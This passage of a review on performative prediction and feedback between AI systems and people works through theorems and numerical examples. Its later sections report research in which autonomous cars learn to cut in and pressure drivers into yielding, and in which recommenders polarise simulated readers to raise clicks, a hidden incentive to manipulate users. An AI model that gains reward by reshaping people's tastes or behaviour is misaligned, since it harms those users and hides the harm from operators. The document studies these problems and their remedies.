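They define *endogenous non-stationarity* as a change in the transition rule or the reward that a system's deployment causes because others adapt to it. Despite the opposite adjective, this is close to exo-feedback, because "endogenous" here means only that the system set the change off. The *train-test-deploy gap* is their name for the shortfall between the forecast reward and the actual one:

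Gap(π) = J_train(π) − J_deploy(π).

J_train is the forecast from historical data, and J_deploy is what policy π earns once others have adapted.

A gap means only that the forecast was too optimistic. Trivedi and colleagues make the stronger claim that optimisation can be *self-undermining*, so that improving a policy on past data makes it worse in use. If θ stands for the policy's adjustable settings, the condition is

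∇J_train · ∇J_deploy < 0,

where ∇ marks the direction of steepest improvement. When the product is negative, following the training data uphill leads downhill in deployment.

Suppose that, in past data, drivers on a main road let in a car waiting at a junction 80 per cent of the time when it edged forward. An automated car edges forward at a share θ of junctions and saves ten seconds whenever someone gives way, so its predicted average saving is 8θ seconds per junction. But drivers learn that the automated car always stops if they keep going, and the share who give way falls to 0.8 − cθ, where c is the strength of their response. The actual average saving is therefore 10θ(0.8 − cθ) seconds per junction.

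| Share of junctions where the car edges forward (θ) | Predicted from past data (seconds) | Weak response, c = 0.2 | Strong response, c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 0.50 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.75 | 6.0 | 4.9 | 1.5 |
| 1.00 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 0.0 |

With the weak response, the prediction is always too high, but edging forward more often still saves time. With the strong response, the saving peaks at θ = 0.5 and disappears by θ = 1, so edging forward more often reduces the saving only beyond θ = 0.5.

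The formal argument in Trivedi and colleagues' appendix splits the effect of a change in θ into two terms:

dJ_deploy/dθ = ∂J_deploy/∂θ + Σ_j (∂J_deploy/∂π_j)(dπ_j/dθ).

The first term is the effect if everyone else carries on as before. The sum adds the effect of each other party j changing its policy π_j in response. At θ = 0.75 with the strong response, a fifth of drivers still give way, so the first term is 10 × 0.2 = 2. The drivers' response contributes 10 × 0.75 × (−0.8) = −6, for a total of −4. Raising θ by 0.01 therefore loses 0.04 seconds per junction, although past data predict a gain of 0.08.

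Trivedi and colleagues show that self-undermining follows if the others respond smoothly and in their own best interests, if their responses harm the system, and if that harm outweighs the direct gain. Their informal claim was that harder exploitation speeds up adaptation, but the proposition assumes this instead of proving it, because it measures how aggressive the exploitation is by how strongly others respond. Only evidence about drivers can settle whether c is 0.2 or 0.8.

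### When people's adaptation hurts the system

The argument applies only if people notice what the system is doing, can respond, and gain by responding. Restaurants notice when customers don't show up, can overbook, and earn more by doing so. Website owners are in a similar position. Trivedi and colleagues describe a decades-long contest in which search tool makers change how they rank pages and website owners adapt. But a pedestrian who meets an automated car once a month may never learn its habits. A commuter with only one road to work can't avoid a car that annoys her, and a driver who loses two seconds at a junction may not think it's worth responding.

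The response must also harm the system, and several of Trivedi and colleagues' examples don't meet this condition. Most of their evidence on how individuals adapt concerns lost skills. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), whom they cite, found that people who regularly navigated by GPS formed weaker mental maps than people who found their own way. This harms those people and makes them need GPS more, but it doesn't make the directions worse. Trivedi and colleagues also cite Arnold and colleagues (2020), who found that predictive text pushed writers towards the suggested phrases, and later evidence that large language models influence how people write and speak. If writers adopt the suggestions, their next words should become easier to predict.

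Trivedi and colleagues treat the lost skills as a sign of self-undermining optimisation, but by their own formula, these cases look more like self-reinforcing optimisation. So do their examples of pricing algorithms. These algorithms, including recent ones built on language models, learn to keep prices high without being instructed to collude, so sellers profit at customers' expense.

Such cases, in which people's adaptation raises the system's score, are still exo-feedback. They may be harder to correct than cases in which a system undermines itself, because the operator sees no fall in performance that would give a reason to investigate.

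### Whether better prediction would solve the problem

Trivedi and colleagues doubt that a sufficiently capable system could simply learn to predict how people will adapt. Historical data can't include the large-scale use of a system that didn't exist, and there are too many people, institutions and algorithms for anyone to model them all. People may also react to the prediction itself. Trivedi and colleagues cite financial markets, where traders who spot a predictable pattern remove it by trading on it, and epidemics, where people who hear a forecast change their behaviour, which alters the course of the disease.

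Markets suit this argument unusually well because traders watch prices all day, can respond at once and make money by doing so. Road users rarely have such strong reasons to adapt. The number of people also matters less when the designer needs only an average, such as the share of drivers who give way. Releasing the car in one district first would provide some data on the new situation, although drivers might respond differently once such cars were everywhere. Performative prediction is an attempt to deal mathematically with reactions to the prediction itself. Trivedi and colleagues describe how others adapt as "uncertain in detail but predictable in kind", so partial forecasts may be possible.

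They also make an argument that would hold even if designers could predict reactions perfectly. They write that an open society needs procedures through which people can contribute what they know, challenge decisions and demand reasons. A company that worked out everyone's reactions in advance and optimised around them would bypass those procedures, and would have to watch people closely to do it. If Caltrans had correctly predicted in 2020 that diesel drivers would move to side streets, someone would still have had to decide whether smoother traffic on Route 24 was worth the noise in Emeryville. Caltrans could have shown residents the forecast and asked them, so the argument limits how designers may use predictions but isn't a reason to avoid making them.

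### Tests that respond and rules that change

In an ordinary test of an AI system, the test cases stay the same whatever the system does. Trivedi and colleagues propose *dynamic evaluation*, in which the other parties adapt to the system during the test. The test's designer must choose how these parties learn, how deeply they reason about one another, what kind of settled outcome to measure and how to compare scores between runs. The parties could be simulated people, human volunteers who return for several sessions, or attackers who learn from each attempt. Trivedi and colleagues find that no existing approach meets all their requirements. They also want evaluations to cover how a system affects people's skills and freedom of choice.

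The edging car shows why such tests are difficult to build. At θ = 1, a simulation would show a saving of six seconds if its builders set c to 0.2, and no saving if they set it to 0.8. They would have to learn the right value from real drivers. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that the usefulness of each method depends on whether the people in the test respond as people would in real life. Volunteers could help estimate c, provided the sessions lasted long enough for habits to form.

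Tests with adaptive counterparties are therefore a way of predicting people's reactions, so the doubts about prediction apply to these tests too. They can still be useful when the predictions are rough. A designer who ran the simulation with both values would learn that edging forward at half the junctions saves at least two seconds with either value, while edging forward at all of them might save nothing.

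Trivedi and colleagues also want developers to treat institutions as part of the design. These include rules, reputation systems and procedures for revising the rules as people adapt. Their example is online markets for AI agents, where the rules for bidding and reputation could be learned. In their restaurant story, a deposit on every booking would make phantom reservations expensive. The restaurants could introduce it without forecasting exactly what each booking system would do, which helps if such forecasts are unreliable.

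Trivedi and colleagues argue that existing law is not enough, because a capable system can find gaps in the rules faster than regulators can close them. They add that lawsuits alone did not make cars safe, and that manufacturers also had to build in seat belts and crumple zones. The comparison with cars is a good argument for acting before release. It is less helpful on how to test for people's reactions, because people adapt to an AI system, while the barrier in a crash test doesn't adapt to the car.

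Acting early matters because by the time a technology's harms are undeniable, people may depend on it so heavily that it is hard to change. Trivedi and colleagues, following David Collingridge, call this the Collingridge dilemma. It is a reason not to rely on a changelog alone. Caltrans could switch off the hypothetical controller in a day, but diesel drivers who had got used to the side streets might keep using them.

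Trivedi and colleagues also observe that developers can update AI systems in days, while people and institutions take weeks, months or years to adjust. This is a problem for their own proposals, because rules may lag behind the systems they govern. It is also a problem for Reward Reports. Caltrans retrains the controller about every six weeks, so drivers may still be getting used to one version when the next arrives, and officials may then attribute a change in traffic to the wrong version.

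## The view that people's reactions can be modelled

Some researchers treat people's reactions as a regularity that a system can learn. A bank that raises interest rates, for example, needs to predict only how many more borrowers will default, not what each one will do. Performative prediction turns this idea into a general theory. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) points out that the theory assumes people respond smoothly and doesn't model their reasons. Researchers working on self-driving cars have modelled the reasons too, by estimating what other drivers want and by training cars alongside simulated pedestrians who learn.

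### Predictions that change their own data

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank whose model rates a loan applicant as risky. The bank therefore charges her more interest, and the higher payments make her more likely to default. A forecast can also make itself wrong. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that if enough drivers take the route forecast to be fastest, they congest it.

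Let θ stand for a model's adjustable settings. The *distribution map* D(θ) gives the data that result when an institution uses the model with those settings. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on one case z. Its average over the data that the model itself brings about is the *performative risk*:

PR(θ) = E_{z∼D(θ)} ℓ(z; θ).

Here θ appears twice, because a new model changes both the forecasts and the people they are about. Ordinary retraining allows for only one of these effects. It takes the data produced under the current model θ_t as given and finds the settings that fit them best:

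θ_{t+1} = arg min_θ E_{z∼D(θ_t)} ℓ(z; θ).

A model is *performatively stable* if retraining returns the same model. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a biased coin, and their formulas also fit a simplified bank. Suppose half the applicants have a poor credit record and half a good one. The model forecasts a default rate of 0.5 + θ for the first group and 0.5 − θ for the second. The forecasts determine the interest that people pay, so the actual rates also depend on θ. They are 0.7 + 0.2θ for the first group and 0.3 − 0.2θ for the second. These rates are unrealistically high to keep the arithmetic short.

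| Model | θ | Forecast for the poor-record group | Actual defaults in that group | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained before release | 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 0.33 | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The first model fits the old data, in which everyone paid the same rate and 70 per cent of the group defaulted. After the model is released, 74 per cent default. Retraining raises the forecast to 74 per cent, and defaults then rise to 74.8 per cent. With further retraining, the forecast and the default rate converge at 75 per cent.

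Compared with the stable model, the optimal model exaggerates the risk, which pushes more people with poor records into default and lets more people with good records repay. Defaults are easier to predict when their probability is closer to 0 or 100 per cent, so the error falls. A bank that minimised performative risk would therefore have a reason to make its customers more predictable.

### When retraining settles

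Perdomo and colleagues' main theorem gives a condition under which repeated retraining reaches a stable point. It involves three quantities:

- ε, the *sensitivity*, limits how far the data move when the settings change by one unit. The distance between two sets of data is the "earth mover's distance", the least average distance by which one would have to shift the cases in one set to turn it into the other.
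- β, the *smoothness*, limits how much the slope of the loss changes when the data or the settings change by one unit. With a large β, a small change in the data can push the model hard.
- γ, the *strong convexity*, is the least curvature of the loss as the settings vary. In a steep-sided valley a push barely moves the lowest point, while in a nearly flat one it can move it a long way.

If G(θ) is the model that retraining produces from the data D(θ), then for any two models

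‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) ‖θ − θ′‖.

When ε < γ/β, the factor εβ/γ is below one, and each retraining multiplies the model's distance from a single stable point by at most that factor. In the bank example, β and γ are both 2 and ε is 0.2, so the factor is 0.2. The forecast starts 5 points from its final value and is 1 point away after one retraining and 0.2 points away after two.

This generalises the rule that a loop settles if its gain is below one. In the cut-in example, drivers' sensitivity of 4 corresponds to ε and retraining's sensitivity of 0.1 corresponds to β/γ (counting only how the loss responds to the data), which gives the same loop gain of 0.4. A model with many settings can change in many directions, and εβ/γ is an upper limit on the gain in all of them. A value above one therefore doesn't prove that retraining will run away, although Perdomo and colleagues construct cases in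 which it fails to settle.

The curvature condition matters as well. Suppose the loss is yθ, a straight line in θ, with θ between −1 and 1, and people's response makes y equal to εθ. A straight-line loss is lowest at one end of the range, so retraining from θ = 1 jumps to −1, then back to 1, and so on forever, even if people hardly respond.

A second theorem shows that stable and optimal models are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the maximum rate at which the loss changes with the data. When people respond weakly to a model, ε is small, so a company loses little by using a stable model instead of an optimal one.

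Real responses are often neither weak nor smooth. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) give the example of public schools that help students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. In data from Wisconsin, the likelihood of graduating jumps at the cutoff. A tiny change in a forecast can change whether a student gets help, so no finite ε bounds the response.

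An extreme version of this school illustrates Perdomo and colleagues' simplest counterexample, in which no single forecast is stable. Students whose forecast chance of graduating is 50 per cent or less get help and all graduate, while the others all fail. If the forecast is 0 for everyone, they all graduate, so retraining raises it to 100 per cent. Then nobody gets help and everyone fails, so retraining sets it back to 0.

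### Advances in 2025 and 2026

Farina and Perdomo avoid this problem by letting the institution pick a model at random from a list, called a mixture. A mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data that the whole mixture produced. They prove that a large family of standard learning methods, including gradient descent, produces stable mixtures however people respond. The methods only have to be "no-regret", meaning that their average loss eventually falls to that of the best fixed model in hindsight. In the school example, a mixture could forecast 49 per cent in half the years and 51 per cent in the rest. Its mean squared error would be 0.2601, compared with 0.25 for the best fixed forecast, 50 per cent, on the same data. Moving the two forecasts closer together would shrink the difference in error further.

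The drawback is that the institution has to release many models. In a second paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) note that a large social media platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. They also call the old assumption of weak influence "patently false in practice". Their new method needs roughly d log(1/δ) releases, where d is the number of settings in the model and δ is the acceptable gap from exact stability. With ten settings and a gap of 0.01, that is about 46 releases, ignoring constants and smaller factors, compared with about 10,000 for the general guarantee in their first paper. A platform could manage 46 in a year or two. But the number grows with d, so a model with a million settings would need millions of releases, more than the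 older method needs.

Farina and Perdomo also show that when εβ/γ is at most one, the average of a suitable mixture is a stable model. When the ratio is well above one, finding a single stable model is in general "PPAD-hard", so computer scientists don't expect any efficient method to exist.

Mandal and colleagues applied the same two targets to reinforcement learning. A policy π is stable if no other policy would earn more in the environment that π has brought about. It is optimal if no other policy would earn more once the environment had responded to that other policy. The two can be very different, as with the invented car that edges forward at junctions. When drivers respond strongly, the optimal policy is to edge forward at half the junctions. But as long as anybody gives way, retraining on the latest records leads the car to edge forward everywhere. Once it does, nobody gives way and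 it saves no time, but the policy is stable because the records contain no evidence that another would do better.

Mandal and colleagues prove that retraining reaches a stable policy if the environment responds smoothly and the designer adds a penalty of strength λ, which favours spreading time evenly over states and actions. Their condition is

λ > 12 S^{3/2} (2ε_r + 5Sε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴,

where S is the number of states, ε_r and ε_p are the sensitivities of the reward and the transition rule, and γ is now the discount factor. Take ten states, a discount factor of 0.9, a reward that doesn't respond at all and a tiny ε_p of 0.001. The penalty strength must then exceed about 190,000, although the total reward can't exceed 10 if each step pays at most 1. A policy trained under such a penalty would almost ignore its reward. Retraining may settle with a much smaller penalty, but this theorem doesn't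 guarantee it.

*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) aims for the optimal policy instead. Its method is the first proven to reach that policy with a reasonable (polynomial) amount of computation. The method compares the rewards of slightly different policies, each measured in the environment that policy produces. Once drivers had got used to each rate, the edging car would save 1.68 seconds per junction if it edged forward at 70 per cent of junctions, and 1.28 seconds if it did so at 80 per cent. The comparison shows that the car should edge forward less often, whereas retraining would make it do so more often. The proof still requires smooth responses, a strong enough penalty and a policy that visits every state often enough. On a real road, the company would also have to wait for drivers' habits to settle before each measurement.

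Mandal found that mixtures help less in reinforcement learning than in prediction. A mixture of policies can always reach *local* stability, where no small change of policy would bring a gain, but it may be unable to reach *global* stability, where no other policy would bring one. This is because the local test weights each state by how often the policies in use visit it, while the global test weights it by how often the alternative policy would. A car that never tries to merge into dense traffic could therefore pass the local test even if merging would work much better. Global stability can be achieved to within some gap if people's responses can change the transition rule only within a limited range.

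Mandal also assumes that the environment responds to the policy in use at the time rather than to the mixture as a whole. That seems doubtful for traffic. If a fleet switched between two policies every day, drivers would probably get used to something in between.

### Planning around another driver

*Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) models an individual driver's decisions, which none of these theorems does. Autonomous cars had traditionally predicted where other cars would go and planned to stay out of their way. This tended to make the autonomous cars defensive and hard for other drivers to understand. Sadigh and colleagues' planner takes into account that the other driver will respond to the car.

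The researchers first estimate what drivers want. As Sadigh, in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, explains, they record people in a driving simulator and assume that each person roughly maximises a reward

R_H = w · φ(x, u_H, u_R).

Here x is the traffic situation, u_H and u_R are the actions of the human and the robot car, and φ lists features such as speed and distance from the lane edges. The weights w show how much each feature matters to the driver. The researchers find them by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain people's behaviour. The planner then predicts the driver's response to each path the car might take, and picks the path that gives the car the highest reward given that response.

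The model allows for mistakes by making the probability of each human action proportional to exp(R_H). Suppose the car wants to merge ahead of a driver, and R_H is −1 if she brakes and −3 if she drives on and has a near miss. The probability that she brakes is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88 per cent. Waiting for her to pass would delay the car by 4 seconds. Merging ahead causes no delay if she brakes and, say, the equivalent of a 30-second delay if she doesn't. The expected delay from merging ahead is therefore equivalent to 0.12 × 30 = 3.6 seconds, so the car merges ahead. In Sadigh and colleagues' own comparison, a car that treated the human driver as a moving obstacle merged behind instead.

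The cars changed what people did in several ways. They merged in front of drivers to slow them down, blocked two lanes to make them move to a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection to get them to go first. Nobody had programmed these manoeuvres as signals. A study with human users suggested that the cars could produce the intended responses. In *Planning for Cars that Coordinate with People*, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) extended the work to cars that estimate a driver's weights during the encounter. Such a car may inch forward at an intersection to find out whether the driver will let it through.

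Sadigh describes similar planning for whole road networks, including setting prices for autonomous rides to account for how human drivers will choose their routes. In one set of simulations, average delay in the best arrangement, where autonomous cars accepted longer routes, was a quarter of that in the worst arrangement in which everybody was selfish. This compares two extremes, so it doesn't measure an improvement on present traffic. But the simulations show that designers can include route choice in a model once they have thought of it.

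These models describe a driver's response during an encounter much better than they describe a change in her habits. The weights w stay the same regardless of how the car has been driving. Suppose that after months of cars merging ahead of her, she resents giving way and values braking at −2.5. The probability that she brakes falls to 62 per cent, and the expected cost of merging ahead rises to 11.3 seconds, but a planner with the old weights still merges ahead. If the company re-estimates the weights, the car starts to wait. Drivers may then relax, the estimated probability of braking may return to 88 per cent, and the car may go back to merging ahead.

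In this example the car changes its behaviour abruptly when the probability of braking crosses 87 per cent. Like the school's cutoff, this can violate the smoothness assumption of the convergence theorems, even if the drivers change gradually.

### Simulators with road users who react

A replay simulator puts a test car into traffic recorded on real roads. The other cars repeat their recorded paths whatever the test car does. If the test car is travelling at 15 metres per second, 20 metres ahead of a recorded car at the same speed, and brakes at 3 metres per second squared, the recorded car hits it 3.7 seconds later. A real driver would have slowed down. Replay can also hide dangers, such as a driver who would have sped up to close a gap.

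In a reactive simulator, the other road users respond to the test car. Their responses may come from a formula, as in the Intelligent Driver Model, or from a policy learned from data. But a simulated road user can respond to every move the car makes and still behave the same way on the hundredth encounter as on the first.

| Other road users | Respond during an encounter | Change their habits when the car's policy changes |
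|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic | No | No |
| Intelligent Driver Model | Yes, by a fixed formula | No |
| Driver model of Sadigh and colleagues | Yes, by a fixed reward | Only if somebody estimates the reward again |
| Pedestrians who learn with the car | Yes | During training only |

Comparing simulated traffic with recordings is a natural way to check realism. A simulator that does well on this test behaves as people did in the recorded situations, but the test can't show how people would come to treat a car that drives unlike anything in the recordings.

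In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving Under Pedestrian Behavioral Uncertainty*, Aryan, Raghupathruni and colleagues (2026) trained a car and 12 pedestrians together on a small map with two junctions and six crosswalks. Each pedestrian followed a scripted route, but a learned policy controlled when they went and when they waited. Each time a pedestrian went, the chance of jaywalking was between 0 and 25 per cent, depending on a personal trait hidden from the car. The car could travel at up to 30 km/h and had 50 seconds to reach its goal without hitting anyone.

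The researchers also trained a car on its own among scripted pedestrians who never waited. They then tested both cars with both kinds of pedestrian, running each combination 500 times.

| Car trained with | Tested with | Reached its goal | Hit a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted pedestrians | Scripted pedestrians | 65% | 20% |
| Scripted pedestrians | Learned pedestrians | 65% | 16% |
| Learning pedestrians | Scripted pedestrians | 76% | 16% |
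| Learning pedestrians | Learned pedestrians | 78% | 14% |

Joint training cut collisions from 20 to 14 per cent. Replacing only the car or only the pedestrians cut them to 16 per cent, so some of the improvement came from pedestrians getting out of the way. With 500 runs, the gap between 16 and 14 per cent could be chance. There is better evidence that the jointly trained car reached its goal more often even among scripted pedestrians. *Modeling Interactions of Autonomous Vehicles and Pedestrians with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an earlier experiment with a learning car and a learning pedestrian, suggests that this is because the car meets a wider range of behaviour in training.

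Aryan and colleagues describe the pedestrians' waiting as emergent, but they had given pedestrians a small bonus for waiting near a fast-approaching car. They gave the car no reward for stopping, so that it wouldn't yield indefinitely. These choices encouraged the pedestrians to do much of the adapting.

When the researchers removed jaywalking, the collision rate fell only from 16 per cent to 15. This is puzzling because jaywalkers made up 13 per cent of crossings but 62 per cent of collisions, and the car averaged 8.1 metres per second within three metres of them, close to its top speed of 8.3. If jaywalking had caused those collisions, removing it should have cut the rate to about 6 per cent. Perhaps the car hit many of the same pedestrians on crosswalks instead.

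The simulation also leaves out a reaction that would matter for exo-feedback, because a pedestrian's tendency to jaywalk doesn't depend on how the car drives. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would jaywalk more in front of cars that reliably stop. Aryan and colleagues present joint training as a way to generate test scenarios and don't claim that real pedestrians share a goal with the car. None of the five systems they compare, including their own, had been evaluated outside simulation. They also cite Birchler and colleagues, who found that simulation-based tests of self-driving cars don't always match people's sense of what is realistic. Simulated pedestrians that learn are therefore useful for finding weaknesses in a car, but they shouldn't yet be treated as a forecast of what real pedestrians will do.

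### A stable point can be bad for participants

In the bank example, the stable model's forecasts are perfectly accurate on average, yet applicants with poor records default 75 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent if the bank charged everyone the same. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) makes the more general point that a predictor can shape outcomes and still make forecasts that no efficient test can tell apart from them. Passing such tests does not establish whether the forecasts are useful. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) cites a famous case from economic sociology, in which MacKenzie and Millo found that a formula for pricing options "made itself true" because traders began to act on it.

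The problem is worse in the school example. If the forecast chance of graduating is 50 per cent, all the students get help and graduate, and the squared error is 0.25. At 51 per cent, none of them get help and they all fail, but the error is 0.26, so a designer who looked only at accuracy would see almost no difference between the two forecasts.

Defenders of the theory can reply that the designer chose the wrong loss. The school could add a penalty of 1 for each student who fails, which would make the second forecast far worse than the first. This reply works for optimal models but not for stable ones. During retraining, the students' outcomes are held fixed, so the penalty is the same for every candidate model and doesn't affect which one is selected. A designer who cares about what happens to participants therefore needs both a loss that includes their interests and a method designed to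 find the optimum, such as Chen and Huang's.

*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* rejects the search for an equilibrium and calls for continuous engagement by institutions instead. But the search is compatible with this engagement. Somebody has to decide what should count towards the loss and revisit that decision as people change, and an estimate of how strongly people respond would help them.

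### The first estimate comes from people who have not met the system

Before a system is released, there are no data on how people respond to it. Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on a real credit dataset, but had to assume a formula for how applicants would change their features. Aryan and colleagues likewise chose the rewards for the pedestrians they modelled. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) observes that Perdomo and colleagues' theoretical framework also can't define the effect of the first release, because it compares models with one another but never with having no model.

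Data from early users may also be misleading. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) considers an app whose existing and potential users both react to its predictions. In the worst case, existing users behave as the app predicts while the wider population does the opposite. The model would then look more accurate to the company while becoming less accurate for everyone else. Rodemann and colleagues also find a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it, so a system that strongly affects people may be a poor way to measure them.

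Designers don't need the whole distribution map in advance. Stable mixtures require no assumption about how people respond, and Chen and Huang's method measures the response as it runs. Field trials with road users can supply a first estimate.

But learning from releases makes each release an experiment on the people who meet the system. Gilbert and colleagues warn in the white paper that optimising a system by reinforcement learning involves experiments on people, but technology companies aren't held to the established ethical standards for them. The company would have to run the edging car for months at settings that annoy people before learning that the settings were too high. Modelling reduces the number of bad policies a company has to try on the public, but not to zero.

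### A car that predicts yielding can learn to force it

A planner that predicts people will brake can exploit this. Sadigh and colleagues' cars cut in front of drivers and blocked lanes because the cars' model predicted that people would give way. In *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023), a simulated car first tests how fast a driver wants to go. It then brakes in front of a fast driver until she changes lane. The manoeuvre is meant to help her, since the car steers her towards the widest gap in the next lane, but she hasn't asked for help and has little choice.

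Better prediction can make such behaviour more attractive. In the merging example, the car waits if the driver brakes 62 per cent of the time but cuts in if she brakes 88 per cent of the time, so it would delay the most considerate drivers most.

Sadigh replies that people influence each other on the road all the time. A human driver who wants to change lanes nudges towards the next lane so that the cars there slow down. A car that never influenced anybody might never get onto a busy motorway. Sadigh reports that cars that plan to influence other drivers in this way are more efficient and, in many settings, safer.

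Designers can also include the other driver's lost time in the car's reward. Suppose braking delays her by 2 seconds. Merging ahead then delays her by 1.8 seconds on average, and the car will wait if its reward weights her time at least a quarter as heavily as its passenger's. But like any repaired reward, this one covers only the harms that designers can measure, and a car could still benefit from teaching drivers to be timid. Other researchers would rather remove the car's incentive to change people than try to penalise every way of doing it.

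## The view that AI systems should gain nothing from changing people

A recommender rewarded for each click can increase its reward by getting better at predicting what people will like, or by changing people so that their clicks become easier to predict. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) regard changing people in this way as cheating in many cases, such as news recommendation. They want to manage the system's incentives so that training doesn't lead it to seek reward by changing people, rather than try to penalise every way it could do so.

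For a recommender, the incentive follows a causal path:

recommendation → tastes → later clicks → reward

Suppose a video site shows a viewer clips about a celebrity feud. She develops a taste for them and clicks on more of them the next month, and each click adds to the recommendation system's reward. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) describes a test for whether the system has an incentive to control her tastes. Imagine that the system could choose its effect on her tastes separately from all the recommendation's other effects. The system has the incentive if that choice would affect its reward.

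Researchers have tried to interrupt this path in several places.

| Method | Link affected | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| One-step planning horizon | Later clicks → reward | Today's recommendation gets no credit for later clicks |
| Context swapping | Later clicks → reward | A different copy of the system gets the credit |
| Preference-shift penalty | Recommendation → tastes | The link stays, but changing tastes costs reward |
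| Path-specific objective | Recommendation → tastes | The designer calculates the reward as if the link did not exist |

### How short-sighted systems can still learn to influence the future

Krueger and colleagues found that a one-step planning horizon, which looks like the easiest fix, can fail even though a system that ignores the future shouldn't invest in changing anybody. They distinguish an incentive that is merely *present*, because influencing people would raise the score, from one that is *revealed*, because the training method can find it.

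Their test is a prisoner's dilemma in which a program plays against its own previous move. It gets these rewards:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gives half a point more in the current round, but a program that always cooperates averages 0 per round, while one that always defects averages −0.5. In this test, cooperating stands for influencing the future, so a program with a one-step horizon passes if it defects.

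With ordinary training, the programs almost always passed. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate. Each copy still ignored the future, but a copy that usually cooperates has probably just cooperated, so it scores 0 at selection. A copy that usually defects scores −0.5 and is more likely to be replaced.

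Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each move from experience, can reveal the incentive, as selection can. It cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs. The method can attribute the effect of one move to the next. If 90 per cent of cooperative moves follow cooperation and 90 per cent of defections follow defection, defecting appears to earn −0.4 on average and cooperating −0.1.

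Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, rotates the programs through copies of the environment, so the benefit of cooperating goes to whichever program arrives next. This brought cooperation close to its normal level in most tests, but some small populations still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

The remedy didn't work in a simulated news recommender. Its readers became more interested in whatever topic the system put at the top, and those who liked the top article visited more often. Over 20 runs, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but readers' interests also drifted faster and further. Among equally accurate recommenders, population-based training caused extra drift only above 60 per cent accuracy, so tests on a weak recommender would have missed the problem. Krueger and colleagues built the drift into the simulated readers, so the experiment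 is evidence about training methods rather than real readers.

### User tampering

A recommender may change people's tastes even if its training didn't take advantage of that effect. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) distinguishes the two cases by comparing the trained policy with the one the same training would produce if recommendations couldn't affect tastes. If the two policies would make different recommendations in some situation, the original policy exploits *user tampering*.

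Kasirzadeh and Evans tested this with a Q-learning recommender and five simulated readers, from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. In each run the recommender made 30 recommendations, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The strongly left-wing reader began with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance of clicking on a right-wing one. Drawing on research into polarisation, they assumed that articles from the opposing side make a partisan reader more likely to click on her own side's articles, up to a 75 per cent chance.

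With left-wing readers, the recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the run learning their preferences. It then showed them mainly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on, before switching to left-wing ones in the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing readers. It didn't change the centrist's preferences because it had no way to do so.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can increase clicks. Suppose each opposing article multiplies the strongly left-wing reader's chance of clicking on a left-wing one by 1.1. After seven opposing articles, the chance reaches the 75 per cent limit. On average, the recommender would get 0.7 clicks from those seven articles and about 17 from the remaining 23, or about 18 in total. Showing her left-wing articles throughout would get only 12.

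Kasirzadeh and Evans also report that a crude alternative earned similar rewards by recommending at random for the first third of the run and then sticking with whichever source had done best. They take this as a sign that tampering was unnecessary. But about three of the ten random articles would have come from the opposing side, which on the invented numbers would raise the reader's chance of clicking from 40 to about 55 per cent. Some of the alternative's success may therefore have come from accidentally polarising readers.

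Several earlier remedies dealt with systems that tamper with their own reward function. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that most of these don't carry over to recommenders, because they require that a hidden quantity has no effect on what the system observes. In a recommender, the hidden quantity is users' tastes, which affect the clicks it learns from.

### Penalising changes in taste

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues want companies to estimate how a recommender would change people before they release it. They train a model on past choices, using an assumed rule for how tastes lead to choices, and use it to simulate how users would respond to the new recommender.

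The company also needs a standard for judging the changes. Carroll and colleagues use two: the user's original tastes, and the tastes she would have developed if the recommendations had been random. In their experiment, the penalised recommender maximises

r(u_π) + r(u₀) + r(u_random).

Each term measures how much the user would engage with the items she chooses under policy π, given a different set of tastes. The term u_π uses the tastes she develops under π, u₀ uses her original tastes, and u_random uses the tastes she would develop under random recommendations.

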